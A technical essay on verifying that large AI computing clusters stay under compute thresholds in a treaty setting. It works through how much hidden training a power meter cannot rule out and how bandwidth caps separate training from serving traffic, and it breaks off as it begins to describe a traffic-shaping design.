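# Minimum monitoring to confirm that a large computing cluster is not used for dangerous AI development

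## The question a verifier has to answer, and the access it has

Compute verification means having an outside party check what the owner of a large computing cluster does with it. It is a young branch of AI governance and takes many of its ideas from nuclear arms control. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips that work together for weeks or months. These chips are expensive, use a lot of electricity and, unlike code or data, cannot be copied. A government that wants to limit AI development, or to know whether a rival is keeping to an agreed limit, can therefore start with the chips.

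*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can reliably detect facilities down to about 10 megawatts, enough power for some 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Determining what a large cluster is computing is harder than finding it, because the same hardware can train a new model, answer questions with an old one or simulate the weather.

The operator owns or runs the cluster and has to show that it complies with some rule. Many papers call the operator the "prover", a term from computer security. The verifier, usually a government or an inspectorate, checks compliance without taking the operator's reports on trust. The workload is whatever the chips are computing at a given moment.

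In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) ask what the "minimum viable product", or simplest arrangement that works, would be for knowing that a large cluster is not being used for dangerous AI development "in a low-access setting". They give power monitoring and interconnect restrictions as examples and leave the rest open. With low access, the verifier may place sensors and restrict connections, but may not see code, data, model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) or the content of network traffic. A companion question covers domestic monitoring with more access and trust, where a cloud provider might even read its customers' code.

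Barnett and Scher expect monitoring to be easier to agree on politically if it intrudes as little as possible, given worries about privacy and authoritarian abuse. Rival states also have reason to limit a verifier's access to protect their secrets. An inspector who can read a model's weights can steal them, and a military data centre may hold secrets unrelated to AI.

Before the agenda appeared, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, looked for the smallest set of actions a verifier could demand in order to catch a rule-breaking training run with high probability. Shavit proposed three measures. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The operator would keep a transcript of every training run, with data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, so that inspectors who sampled some chips could confirm that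 the declared run would have produced the saved weights. Governments would also track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. The scheme protects confidentiality fairly well, but it needs chips that can prove they are running the monitoring firmware, and Shavit acknowledged that many of the hundreds of thousands already sold lack the security features for it. It also needs the operator's cooperation, and the low-access question is what a verifier can confirm without it.

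### What training and inference do with the hardware

A chip here means a processor built to do huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. A node is one server, typically with eight such chips and very fast links between them. A cluster is many nodes on a shared network, which is usually around ten times slower per chip than the links inside a node.

An AI model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. In pre-training, the large first phase, the cluster repeats one cycle many thousands of times. Each group of chips takes a different share of a batch of text. In the forward pass, the chips run the text through the model and measure the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, they work back through the calculation to find how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. The results for all the parameters make up the gradient.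 Because each group has processed different text, the groups then exchange their gradients over the network and average them. Finally, the optimiser update uses the average to change the parameters, and the next batch begins.

The arithmetic is predictable enough to regulate. Its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation. For each token (a word or piece of a word) the forward pass costs about 2 FLOP per parameter and the backward pass about twice that. A model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens therefore needs roughly

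*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

operations. Seventy billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens come to about 10^24 FLOP.

Inference, also called serving, means running a finished model to produce outputs. It uses only forward passes and has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, which keeps their arithmetic units busy. In the second, decode, they produce the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must fetch the model's parameters from memory again but do relatively little arithmetic with them, so the arithmetic units are idle much of the time.

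Training and serving draw power in different patterns. In ordinary pre-training, thousands of chips work in step. They draw close to full power during the forward and backward passes and less while they wait for gradients, in a cycle that repeats roughly on a timescale of seconds. Serving mixes prefill and decode for many users whose requests arrive at different times, so the power swings of individual chips partly cancel, and total power tends to follow the daily pattern of demand.

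Training and inference differ even more in their network traffic. At two bytes per parameter, the gradient of the 70-billion-parameter model above is 140 gigabytes, and each group of chips must share it at every update. During inference, a long answer to a user is a few kilobytes of text. Inference on a model too big for one chip also creates heavy traffic, but that traffic can stay inside a node or a small group of nodes.

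All of this assumes that the operator has no reason to hide anything. An operator who wants training to resemble serving can change its rhythm, number format or frequency of exchange, though this slows training somewhat. Tests are needed to measure how much it slows training and how much a verifier can still detect.

### From "dangerous development" to a rule with a number in it

No sensor registers danger. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty text that shows how the translation might go. Their draft defines dangerous AI activities as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating artificial superintelligence, which in turn means an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. As a standard for inspectors this is useless, and the draft replaces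 it with limits on computation:

- a ban on any training run above 10^24 FLOP;
- a ban on further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP;
- prior approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP;
- compulsory declaration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The operation count is the higher of the total in the number format actually used and its equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, so an operator gains nothing by switching to less demanding arithmetic.

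Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Scher and Thiergart earlier gave much the same reason for using pre-training compute as a stand-in for ability, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). The verifier then has to determine whether a cluster has carried out a pre-training run above some compute threshold, which measurements can help answer.

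This threshold is an imperfect substitute, and the draft describes its figures as best guesses. The ban would already cover a repeat of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The draft also cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to drop to about 3 × 10^23 after one year to correspond to the same level of ability. The draft would restrict research to slow the trend, but metering a data centre cannot verify that restriction. A pre-training threshold also misses some activities that might count as dangerous, such as large-scale reinforcement learning or research that AI models carry out.

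The draft also requires extensive access. For the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, operators must hand over all training code and give supervised access to the data. According to its commentary on monitoring declared clusters, power draw, heat and network bandwidth measured at the perimeter can give "some clues", but reasonable assurance would probably take some combination of stronger measures, such as tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors in the building. Barnett and Scher, who six months earlier had asked what the minimum would be, co-wrote the draft. Any low-access package has to overcome their doubt that perimeter measurements are enough.

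As of December 2026 no treaty or law in force obliges an operator to accept such monitoring, and Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will for their agreement did not exist. The closest legal precedent was a duty to report: a United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) recall in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*

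### The access ladder

A verifier's access can range from a meter outside the building to an inspector reading source code, with several degrees in between. The table orders them by how much the operator gives up.

| Access | What the verifier learns | Whose hardware the verifier relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Meter on the supply cable | Total energy and the course of power over time | Its own meter |
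| Limit on traffic between groups of chips | How much data can cross a boundary, never what the data are | Its own limiting device, and a check that no other link exists |
| Chip telemetry | Utilisation, temperature and power, chip by chip | The operator's chips and firmware |
| Content of traffic | Prompts and answers, and possibly gradients | A tap that both sides have examined |
| Code, data and weights | The workload itself | Security features in the chips, or a separate cluster that both sides trust |

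Low access covers the meter, the traffic limit and the telemetry. Readings get more detailed further down the table, but not more trustworthy. Telemetry, the clearest case, gives far more detail than a cable meter, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that utilisation counters and on-chip clocks take their readings from chips the operator controls. To rely on them when the operator might be cheating, a verifier would need tamper-resistant read-out and monitoring firmware that can prove its own integrity, and they judge that these do not yet exist. A clamp on a power cable, or an antenna or thermal camera beside the rack, takes readings that do not pass through anything the operator built or programmed.

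That independence comes with a limitation: the verifier can't observe the computation directly. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes tamper-detecting power meters and bandwidth monitors that technicians could add to existing hardware. These devices can authenticate their own measurements of energy use and communication patterns but nothing internal to the computation, so a verifier has to infer the workload from those measurements.

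Traffic limits make a forbidden activity impractical rather than detecting it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a very slow connection to everything else. The slow connection has enough bandwidth for inference tokens but too little for training gradients. They thought that classifying workloads from power and similar outside measurements would probably be difficult against a determined state, and considered bandwidth limits especially promising. They say the limits need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code. However, people must be on site to check that no extra cable bypasses the cap.

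Reading the content of traffic requires more than low access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every link between a data centre and the outside world. A separate cluster could later use the taps' records to replay the inputs and confirm the outputs. The design does not cover the physical search for secret transmitters, which others would have to carry out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six separate layers of verification and also considers taps between servers or even single chips, which might capture the data exchanged during training.

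The verifier learns the most from the options at the bottom of the table. Security features in the chips could sign certificates stating which code produced which model, and Baker and colleagues consider this the most transparent option. But they warn that individual researchers on small budgets have repeatedly broken the hardware security of leading companies, and that a flaw in the silicon may force the replacement of millions of chips. Re-running a sample of the declared work on a trusted cluster avoids relying on the chips' security features, but someone must build and guard that cluster.

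Human inspection supports every row. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to give continuous coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include limits on bandwidth or latency, four include measurements from outside the chip, and none relies on a power meter alone.

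If states do not trust the lighter methods, the alternatives are burdensome. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two: full visibility into every workload, or keeping chips switched off, with a rival's inspectors confirming that they are. Chips that are off serve no customers, so a cheap, tolerable check could have great economic value even if it is imperfect.

### What would count as reasonable confidence

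Verifiers cannot be certain, and the proposals seldom specify how much confidence would be enough. Shavit wanted detection "with high probability", and Scher and colleagues wrote of "reasonable assurance". A usable standard of reasonable confidence needs three figures. The detection rate is the share of prohibited activity that the monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is how often it flags permitted work. The time to detection is how long the verifier must watch before the monitor flags prohibited activity.

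Any one of these is easy to improve by making the others worse. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm every day catches every violation, but it also flags every honest operator. Suppose instead that a monitor gives one verdict a day and wrongly flags honest work on 1% of days. Over three months, an honest operator has about a 60% chance of triggering at least one alarm. If the monitor also has a 10% chance each day of catching a real violation, it is almost certain to detect cheating that continues for three months, provided that each day is an independent trial. Often the days will not be independent, because a disguise that works one day will probably work the next. And if the forbidden run takes a single day, the chance of catching it stays at 10%.

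How much an alarm proves also depends on how rare cheating is. If 100 of 10,000 observation periods contain a violation, a monitor that flags 90% of violations and 5% of honest periods will produce 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. An alarm from this monitor can justify a closer look, such as a visit or a demand to re-run some work, but it could hardly justify sanctions.

Baker and colleagues note that methods based on sampling and approximation may fail to distinguish small violations from statistical noise. A detection rate therefore means little unless the scale of the activity it refers to is also given.

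### A reference cluster

To put calculations and experiments on one scale, it helps to fix a cluster. Take 100,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The A100 dates from 2020 and is well behind current hardware, but it is the chip on which Kimpson and colleagues measured how much computation a power reading can leave unexplained. Its peak speed in the usual 16-bit formats is 312 trillion operations per second (312 TFLOP/s). Real training runs do not reach the peak, and 40% is a plausible utilisation. The cluster then performs

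100,000 × 312 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.25 × 10^19 FLOP per second,

and completes a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 93 days. By peak speed it equals some 31,500 H100s, about two thousand times the size at which the draft agreement would require a declaration.

An operator could use only part of the cluster for a forbidden run. The next table shows how long the run would take to reach each threshold if it used all of the cluster, a tenth of it or a hundredth of it, at the same utilisation.

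| Size of run | Whole cluster | 10% of it | 1% of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP (monitoring begins in the draft) | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| 10^23 FLOP (limit for further training of old models) | 2.2 hours | 22 hours | 9 days |
| 10^24 FLOP (general ban in the draft) | 22 hours | 9 days | 93 days |
| 10^26 FLOP (former US reporting threshold) | 93 days | 2.5 years | 25 years |

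The compute threshold strongly affects how precise and how fast monitoring must be. To rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP within three months, the verifier only needs to detect whether the operator has diverted most of the cluster. If the threshold is 10^24 FLOP over the same period, the verifier must account for the cluster's work to within about 1%, and must raise the alarm in less than a day if the operator uses the whole cluster.

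## Calculation: how much hidden computing a power meter cannot rule out

A verifier can use a power reading to investigate what kind of work a cluster ran, or how much. The shape of the power trace helps identify the kind of work. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, search a facility's power use for the repeating pattern that training produces, and Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, compares a chip's current with a record of permitted work. But compute thresholds limit the amount of work, which governments have so far relied on developers to report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no regime in the EU, the United States or Britain has an independent technical way to check a reported training total.

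Every operation uses energy, so measuring power seems a natural way to check for hidden computing. Baker and colleagues suggest adding up the compute of all declared workloads and comparing it with a total estimated from sensors such as power meters. If the estimated total is higher, the surplus would point to hidden compute. Scher and Thiergart thought it unclear how closely power use tracks a chip's real utilisation, especially if the operator is trying to mislead the verifier. Kimpson and colleagues have since used measurements on A100 chips to calculate how large a surplus could go unnoticed.

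### From watts to operations

Their starting point is a simple equation for the power that a chip draws at time *t*:

*P*(*t*) = *r*(*t*) × *F*(*t*) + *P*₀(*t*)

Here *F* is the number of operations per second and *r* is the energy per operation, in picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). The overhead *P*₀ is the power that goes to everything else, such as leakage current and cooling. If *r* and *P*₀ were fixed and known, the verifier could subtract *P*₀ from the measured power and divide by *r* to get *F*.

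They are not fixed. A chip computes by charging and discharging tiny capacitors, so the energy per operation is

*r* = *α* × (*C* / *N*) × *V*²

where *C* is the capacitance of the circuits involved, *N* the number of operations they complete per clock cycle, *α* the fraction of the circuits that actually switch, and *V* the supply voltage. Narrower number formats use less circuitry and fit more operations into a cycle. The values being multiplied determine how many bits flip. Data that sit far from the arithmetic units cost more to fetch, and a faster clock needs a higher voltage. The operator controls all of this, and a meter on the cable registers none of it separately.

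Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy per operation of one matrix multiplication on an A100 in 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. The number format changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, the values by 1.88 and the location by 1.04. The computing centre did not let them set the clock, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5 for voltage, based on general device physics. Across the combinations, an operation used between 0.786 and 19.5 pJ, a 25-fold range.

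Other measurements support the two larger effects. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that an A100's power varied by up to 67% when only the numbers in the matrices changed. Gregersen and colleagues (2024) saw changes approaching 40% and repeated some of their tests on the newer H100; *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarises their results. For number formats, *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that 8-bit integer arithmetic was 4.8 times as energy-efficient on an A100, and 6.1 times on an H800, as arithmetic in TF32, a reduced-precision format for 32-bit numbers.

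One power trace therefore fits many workloads, since a few operations that each use a lot of energy can draw as much power as many that each use little. Measuring for longer averages out the meter's noise but doesn't remove this ambiguity. The detail of the trace doesn't help determine the total amount of computing either, as long as *r* and *P*₀ can vary freely from moment to moment. Real chips can't vary quite that freely, and Kimpson and colleagues think a verifier who modelled the chips' limits could learn more, but their bound uses only the total energy.

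### The largest hidden workload that raises no alarm

The calculation assumes that nobody can forge the meter reading and that the declared work actually ran, in the number format the operator declared. A power meter cannot confirm the second assumption, so every result below also depends on some other check, such as re-running the work or a cryptographic proof.

Over an observation window, the total energy is

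*E* = *r*_dec × *C*_dec + *r*_hid × *C*_hid + *E*₀

where *C*_dec and *C*_hid are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*_dec and *r*_hid their average costs, and *E*₀ the overhead energy. The verifier knows *C*_dec, but has only a range for the cost of a declared operation, from *r*_min to *r*_max, and a range for the overhead. Honest work could have been expensive and the overhead high. Any total up to

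*r*_max × *C*_dec + *E*₀,max

thus has an innocent explanation, and the verifier has no grounds for an alarm.

Now suppose that the declared work was in fact as cheap as possible and the overhead as low as possible. The energy left over for hidden work is then

(*r*_max − *r*_min) × *C*_dec + Δ*E*₀

with Δ*E*₀ the width of the overhead range. Dividing this by the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation gives the largest number of hidden operations that the energy reading cannot exclude.

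It is easier to compare machines if this number is a share of capacity. Let *C*_max be the number of operations the machine could complete in the window at its peak speed in the declared format. Then *β* is the largest undetectable *C*_hid divided by *C*_max, and *h*, the declared utilisation, is *C*_dec divided by *C*_max. The energy limit becomes a straight line, *s*·*h* + *b*, with

*s* = (*r*_max − *r*_min) / *r*_hid and *b* = Δ*P*₀ / (*r*_hid × *F*_max)

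The slope *s* is the number of hidden operations that could run within the uncertainty about the energy used by one declared operation. The constant *b* is the hidden share that could run within the uncertainty about overhead power, Δ*P*₀ in watts, even with no declared work. *F*_max is the peak speed in the declared format.

Hidden work also needs time on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the window, which leaves 1 − *h*. Hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work, and *γ* is the ratio of the two peak speeds, so at most (1 − *h*)·*γ* fits. The hidden work must respect both limits:

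*β*(*h*) = min[*s*·*h* + *b*, (1 − *h*)·*γ*]

The energy limit rises with *h*, because more declared work provides more cover. The time limit falls, because more declared work leaves less of the machine free. The operator chooses *h*, so the verifier has to plan for the point where the two lines cross:

*s*·*h* + *b* = (1 − *h*)·*γ*, which gives *h*\* = (*γ* − *b*) / (*s* + *γ*)

Putting *h*\* back into either line gives the worst case:

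*β*\* = *γ*(*s* + *b*) / (*s* + *γ*)

This holds as long as *b* is smaller than *γ*. The result can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in operations of the declared format, while hidden operations may run in a faster one.

### The figures for an A100

For the main case, Kimpson and colleagues took declared work in 16-bit floating point and hidden work in 8-bit integers.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
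|---|---|---|
| Cost of a declared operation | 1.10 to 2.19 pJ | The 16-bit combinations among the 60 |
| Lowest cost of a hidden operation | 0.51 pJ | Extra energy as they added more 8-bit work to a ten-second window |
| Width of the overhead range | 41.2 W | 25 readings in five idle states, widened by a 5% meter tolerance |
| *F*_max and *γ* | 312 trillion operations per second; 2 | Nvidia's published peak speeds |

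These give *s* = 1.09 / 0.51 ≈ 2.14 and *b* = 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 0.26, where the factors of a trillion cancel. The worst case is then

*β*\* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) / (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16

at a declared utilisation of 42%.

A chip at 42% utilisation performs about 131 trillion declared operations per second. At the top of the range for energy per operation, these take 287 W, and with the highest overhead a chip doing only declared work could draw about 389 W. At the bottom of both ranges, it would draw only about 204 W. The difference of roughly 184 W would power 361 trillion hidden operations per second at 0.51 pJ each, which is 1.16 times the chip's 16-bit peak.

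The time limit alone would allow a *β* of 2, for a machine that declared no work and ran hidden 8-bit operations throughout. The meter and the format check together cut this to 1.16, which still allows hidden computing equivalent to more than one whole machine.

The true figure may be lower, because the bound assumes that low-energy declared work, low overhead and low-energy hidden work all occur together, and nobody has shown that one schedule can achieve this. To test how much of the bound was achievable, Kimpson and colleagues constructed schedules on a second A100 that hid work while keeping the total energy within the honest range. The largest amount of hidden work that passed was 0.41 of the machine's capacity, at a declared utilisation of about 22%, with less than 1% to spare. The hidden operations were filler and trained no model, but the result shows that the ambiguity doesn't come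 only from pessimistic assumptions in the calculation. For the conditions the researchers measured, the real worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

The figure of 1.16 may also be too low. The clock speed stayed within 3% throughout the main measurements, but a real operator could change it, which would widen the range of energy a computation can use. All the energy readings came from the chip's own counter, which is acceptable in a laboratory, but a verifier's meter on the power feed would also pick up losses in power conversion and cooling, adding to the uncertainty about overhead.

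The calculation needs new figures for newer chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation added a 4-bit format, for which *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports 7,700 trillion operations per second, twice the 8-bit speed. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study from Nvidia, puts the theoretical advantage of 4-bit over 16-bit arithmetic on these chips at four to one. If *γ* rose to 4 and the A100's energy figures stayed the same, *β*\* would be 1.56. The energy figures would change too, so this result only indicates the direction in which faster formats push the bound.

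### What extra knowledge would gain

A verifier who knows more than the total energy can narrow some of the ranges. Kimpson and colleagues sort what the verifier might know into levels, each of which includes everything in the levels above it.

| Added knowledge or assumption | *β*\* | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The declared number format is correct | 1.16 | Needs a separate check of the declared work |
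| Clock speed and data location are known | No figure | No deployable method |
| The verifier re-runs the declared work on its own chips | 0.34 | Depends on knowing the clock |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as two measured transformer blocks | 0.071 | An assumption about the operator's aims |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use | 0.059 | An assumption about the chip's state |

Re-running the declared work lets the verifier measure its energy use instead of allowing for the full range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's, for which the ladder uses 0.05 pJ per operation. This is plausible for chips of the same model, since measurements on three more A100s were within 2 to 3% of the first. Nobody has measured the difference between chip models. At 0.2 pJ, a value Kimpson and colleagues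 suggest for chips from different vendors, *β*\* would be about 0.54.

The gain from re-running almost disappears if the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed. The verifier measures energy at its own clock speed, but the operator's chips may have run at a different speed and therefore a different voltage. Supply voltages are close to 1 volt and vary by about 10% either way. Since energy scales with the square of the voltage, the same operation can use (1.1 / 0.9)² ≈ 1.5 times as much energy at the highest voltage as at the lowest. If it uses 2.19 pJ at the highest voltage, it uses about 1.46 pJ at the lowest, a gap of 0.73 pJ. In the formula, this gap gives a *β*\* of about 0.98, close to the figure of roughly 1 that Kimpson and colleagues give for re-running without any sensing on site. Building a trusted cluster and repeating all the work would therefore lower the bound only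 from 1.16 to about 1.

The paper identifies three ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could certify its own clock readings, the facility could lock its clocks by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the frequency from electromagnetic emissions. None of these methods can be deployed today. Because each step builds on the previous ones, a verifier cannot yet achieve any of the figures of 0.34, 0.071 and 0.059.

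The largest drop after that comes from assuming that the operator wants useful output. The 0.51 pJ floor comes from multiplying zeros, which produces nothing worth hiding. To test useful work, Kimpson and colleagues ran a layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text in two configurations. The one that used less energy needed at least 2.53 pJ per operation, about five times the floor, so the same spare energy can power only a fifth as many hidden operations. They stress that other useful work might need less. A treaty body that relied on the 0.071 figure would be assuming that no operator finds a way to compute something valuable with less energy per operation.

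The last step excludes overhead readings from cold cards on which no program had started, because a working chip cannot be in that state. These included the lowest reading, so excluding them reduces the width of the overhead range from 41.2 W to 31.3 W. Overhead still accounts for about 70% of the remaining bound of 0.059. If a trusted on-site sensor could measure overhead directly, the bound would fall to 0.030.

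Even without a clock reading, *β*\* falls from 1.16 to 0.66 if the verifier can assume that hidden work uses 16-bit arithmetic, as frontier training on A100s very probably would. The assumption is weaker for newer hardware. Pedersen and colleagues monitored a pre-training run on 6,144 Blackwell-generation chips that mixed 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, so a verifier there could not assume that serious training avoids the faster formats.

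### From shares of capacity to days

The reference cluster of 100,000 A100s has a combined peak of 3.12 × 10^19 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Multiplying this peak by *β* gives the highest rate of hidden computing that the meter cannot rule out. Dividing a threshold by that rate gives the time needed to reach the threshold.

| *β* | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 operations |
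|---|---|---|
| 1.16 (meter and declared format) | 7.7 hours | 32 days |
| 0.41 (constructed schedule) | 22 hours | 90 days |
| 0.34 (re-running, clock known) | 26 hours | 109 days |
| 0.071 (hidden work like the measured blocks) | 5 days | 522 days |
| 0.059 (all steps) | 6 days | 629 days |

At 0.41, the hidden rate is about the same as the rate the cluster would reach if it openly trained a model at 40% utilisation. To rule out a run of 10^26 operations over 93 days, the verifier would need a *β* below about 0.40. Re-running with a known clock would barely achieve that.

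Power accounting fails at lower thresholds even if every assumption holds. Of the eight international proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four would ban training above a set number of operations, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27. Ruling out 10^24 operations over the same 93 days would take a *β* of 0.004, about a fifteenth of the best value on the ladder. At 10^27, all the times in the right-hand column become ten times longer, so a hidden run at the bottom step would take 17 years.

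These conversions multiply a single-chip result by 100,000. Kimpson and colleagues do not do this, and they give no bound for a whole facility. Each chip has its own utilisation and time limit, and the operator decides how to spread declared work across chips and formats. How to combine the chips into one precise bound is an open question, so the table gives only orders of magnitude for a facility and no guarantee.

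The operations in the table are also not all useful training FLOP, because a power meter responds to everything the hardware executes, whether or not it contributes to a model. Pedersen and colleagues describe a training run that saved memory by repeating its forward passes. If one forward pass is one unit of work, each step executed about four units, while the standard formula counts three. At that ratio, 10^26 executed operations would count as only 7.5 × 10^25. Real training also runs well below peak speed. For both reasons, a hidden training run would probably take longer than the table shows.

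### Why estimates for honest work are much better

Some studies estimate training compute from hardware readings to within a few per cent, which seems inconsistent with a bound of 1.16. One of them, *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, concerns a small single-board computer that draws at most 25 W. The method subtracts the energy used by idling, memory traffic and fixed overhead from the measured total, then divides the rest by a fitted energy per FLOP. This is the earlier power equation solved for the number of operations, with *r* treated as a constant.

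The constant is a good approximation for honest work. In a test on 21 short training runs with different model sizes and settings, the estimator was fitted on 14 runs and had a mean error of 4.5% on the other seven, over 200 random splits. In 59% of the splits, at least one run was off by more than 10%, even though the factors that dominate the worst case hardly varied. Every run used the same 32-bit format and kept the processor at least 80% busy.

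Pedersen and colleagues show that a clock reading helps estimate how much of its peak arithmetic speed a chip is using. They multiply the share of clock cycles in which the chip's matrix units are active by the ratio of actual to maximum clock speed. In controlled tests on two recent chips, after a correction for padding in the matrices, at least 95% of estimates fell within two percentage points of the true value. Agreement was weaker across 608 production training jobs, where the estimates had a correlation of 0.53 with the utilisation reported by the jobs' own software. The correlation rose to 0.78 after they excluded 82 jobs whose software had miscounted its operations. The method is very useful to an owner checking its own fleet, and in those 82 jobs it was more accurate than the software's figure. A verifier facing a dishonest operator cannot use it in the same way, because both readings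 come from counters on the operator's chips.

An honest estimate also serves a different purpose from a worst-case bound. The estimator is fitted to typical runs and judged by its average error, so runs that use unusually little or unusually much energy for their size may both count as small misses. The bound has to allow for the run that uses the least energy for its size that the hardware permits, because an operator with something to hide can choose it. The 4.5% is also relative to the size of each run, while *β* is relative to all the computing the machine could have done.

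A follow-up to the Jetson work, by the same researcher, gives some idea of what happens in between. It applied the method to 88 training configurations on a pair of V100s, an older data-centre chip. For undisguised runs, the median error was 12.9% using power alone and 10.4% using a small neural network that also took memory and interconnect readings. The researcher then tried several disguises, each using at most twice the normal chip time. The strongest raised the median error to about 25%, and the worst single run was underestimated by 41%. One person designed both the estimator and the disguises, so a better-resourced operator might cause larger errors.

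## Calculation: what a bandwidth cap does to training and to serving

A bandwidth cap limits how fast data can cross the boundary of a node or a pod, which is a fixed group of chips with fast links inside it and restricted links to everything outside. The operator can compute anything inside the boundary, but the cap limits how fast several pods can work together on one model. Unlike a power meter, a cap doesn't require the verifier to infer the number of operations from energy use, a calculation that depends mostly on factors the operator controls.

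### Gradients and tokens

In training, the copies of a model have to average their gradients at every step. Otherwise they would diverge, and the operator would get many poorly trained models instead of one good one. In serving, copies of a finished model can answer different users' questions without exchanging anything, because the questions are independent. *Inference Requirements*, a design guide from the network equipment maker Juniper, describes training traffic as mostly chip-to-chip and inference traffic as mostly requests and responses.

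Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the size of the gap for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of gradients is

671 × 10^9 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.34 TB,

and every copy must send one set and receive another at each step. If a step takes about 10 seconds, the two directions together come to 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, which they round down to 10^11. Serving this model on current hardware involves at most around 10,000 tokens per second per chip. At two bytes per token, a pod of 72 chips needs

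72 × 10,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.4 MB per second.

Even with the rounded figure, training needs about 70,000 times as much traffic as serving.

*Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, lists a fast network with a fixed layout among the assumptions behind centralised training. Without one, the ordinary method fails. In *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Epoch AI calculates that a model of DeepSeek's size would take 5,000 years to train over typical internet connections if copies of the model exchanged full gradients at every step.

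### From the fixed set to a cap on existing chips

The idea of sealing chips into small groups grew out of export controls. Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND proposed it in 2024 under the name "fixed set". The subtitle of their working paper, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, refers to technical solutions that would exempt chips from certain US export classifications.

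*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to limit high-speed connections between chips. In the first, each chip may exchange data at high speed only with the other chips in a fixed set, or pod. Secure hardware checks for altered firmware or added chips and disables the pod's chips if it finds any. In the second, every chip has a cryptographic identity, and a regulator can raise or lower the number of chips each may connect to. Both need security features in the chips. Fixed pods also make repairs awkward, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and a replacement would not belong to the pod.

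Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction from the chips to the network equipment, so that a verifier could apply it to chips already in use. They based an illustrative cap on the bandwidth needed to train and to serve Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on pods of 128 H100 chips. Ordinary training sends about 810 GB of gradients every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second in each direction. Serving needs about 85 KB per second, some 1.5 million times less. They then allowed for an operator who exchanges a hundredth of the data a hundredth as often, which reduces the bandwidth needed for training to 13.1 MB per second. To slow even this kind of training about a hundredfold, they suggested a cap of 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB per second, which is just above what serving requires.

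An operator could also split one model across pods, with each pod holding a few layers and passing its intermediate results, called activations, to the next. Activations are much smaller than gradients but still far larger than the tokens they represent. For a model with unusually small activations, Scher and Thiergart calculated that the cap would limit throughput to 12.5 tokens per second. A hundredfold improvement would raise this to 1,250, compared with the 2.6 million tokens per second that Llama's training run processed.

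### Traffic shaping for today's serving pods

The most detailed design so far is in Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (2026). Lucid has not yet built it, and nobody has tested it against an attacker. The paper's numbers are engineering estimates that Lucid generated with an AI research tool based on Anthropic's Claude, but the formula behind them is short enough to check by hand.

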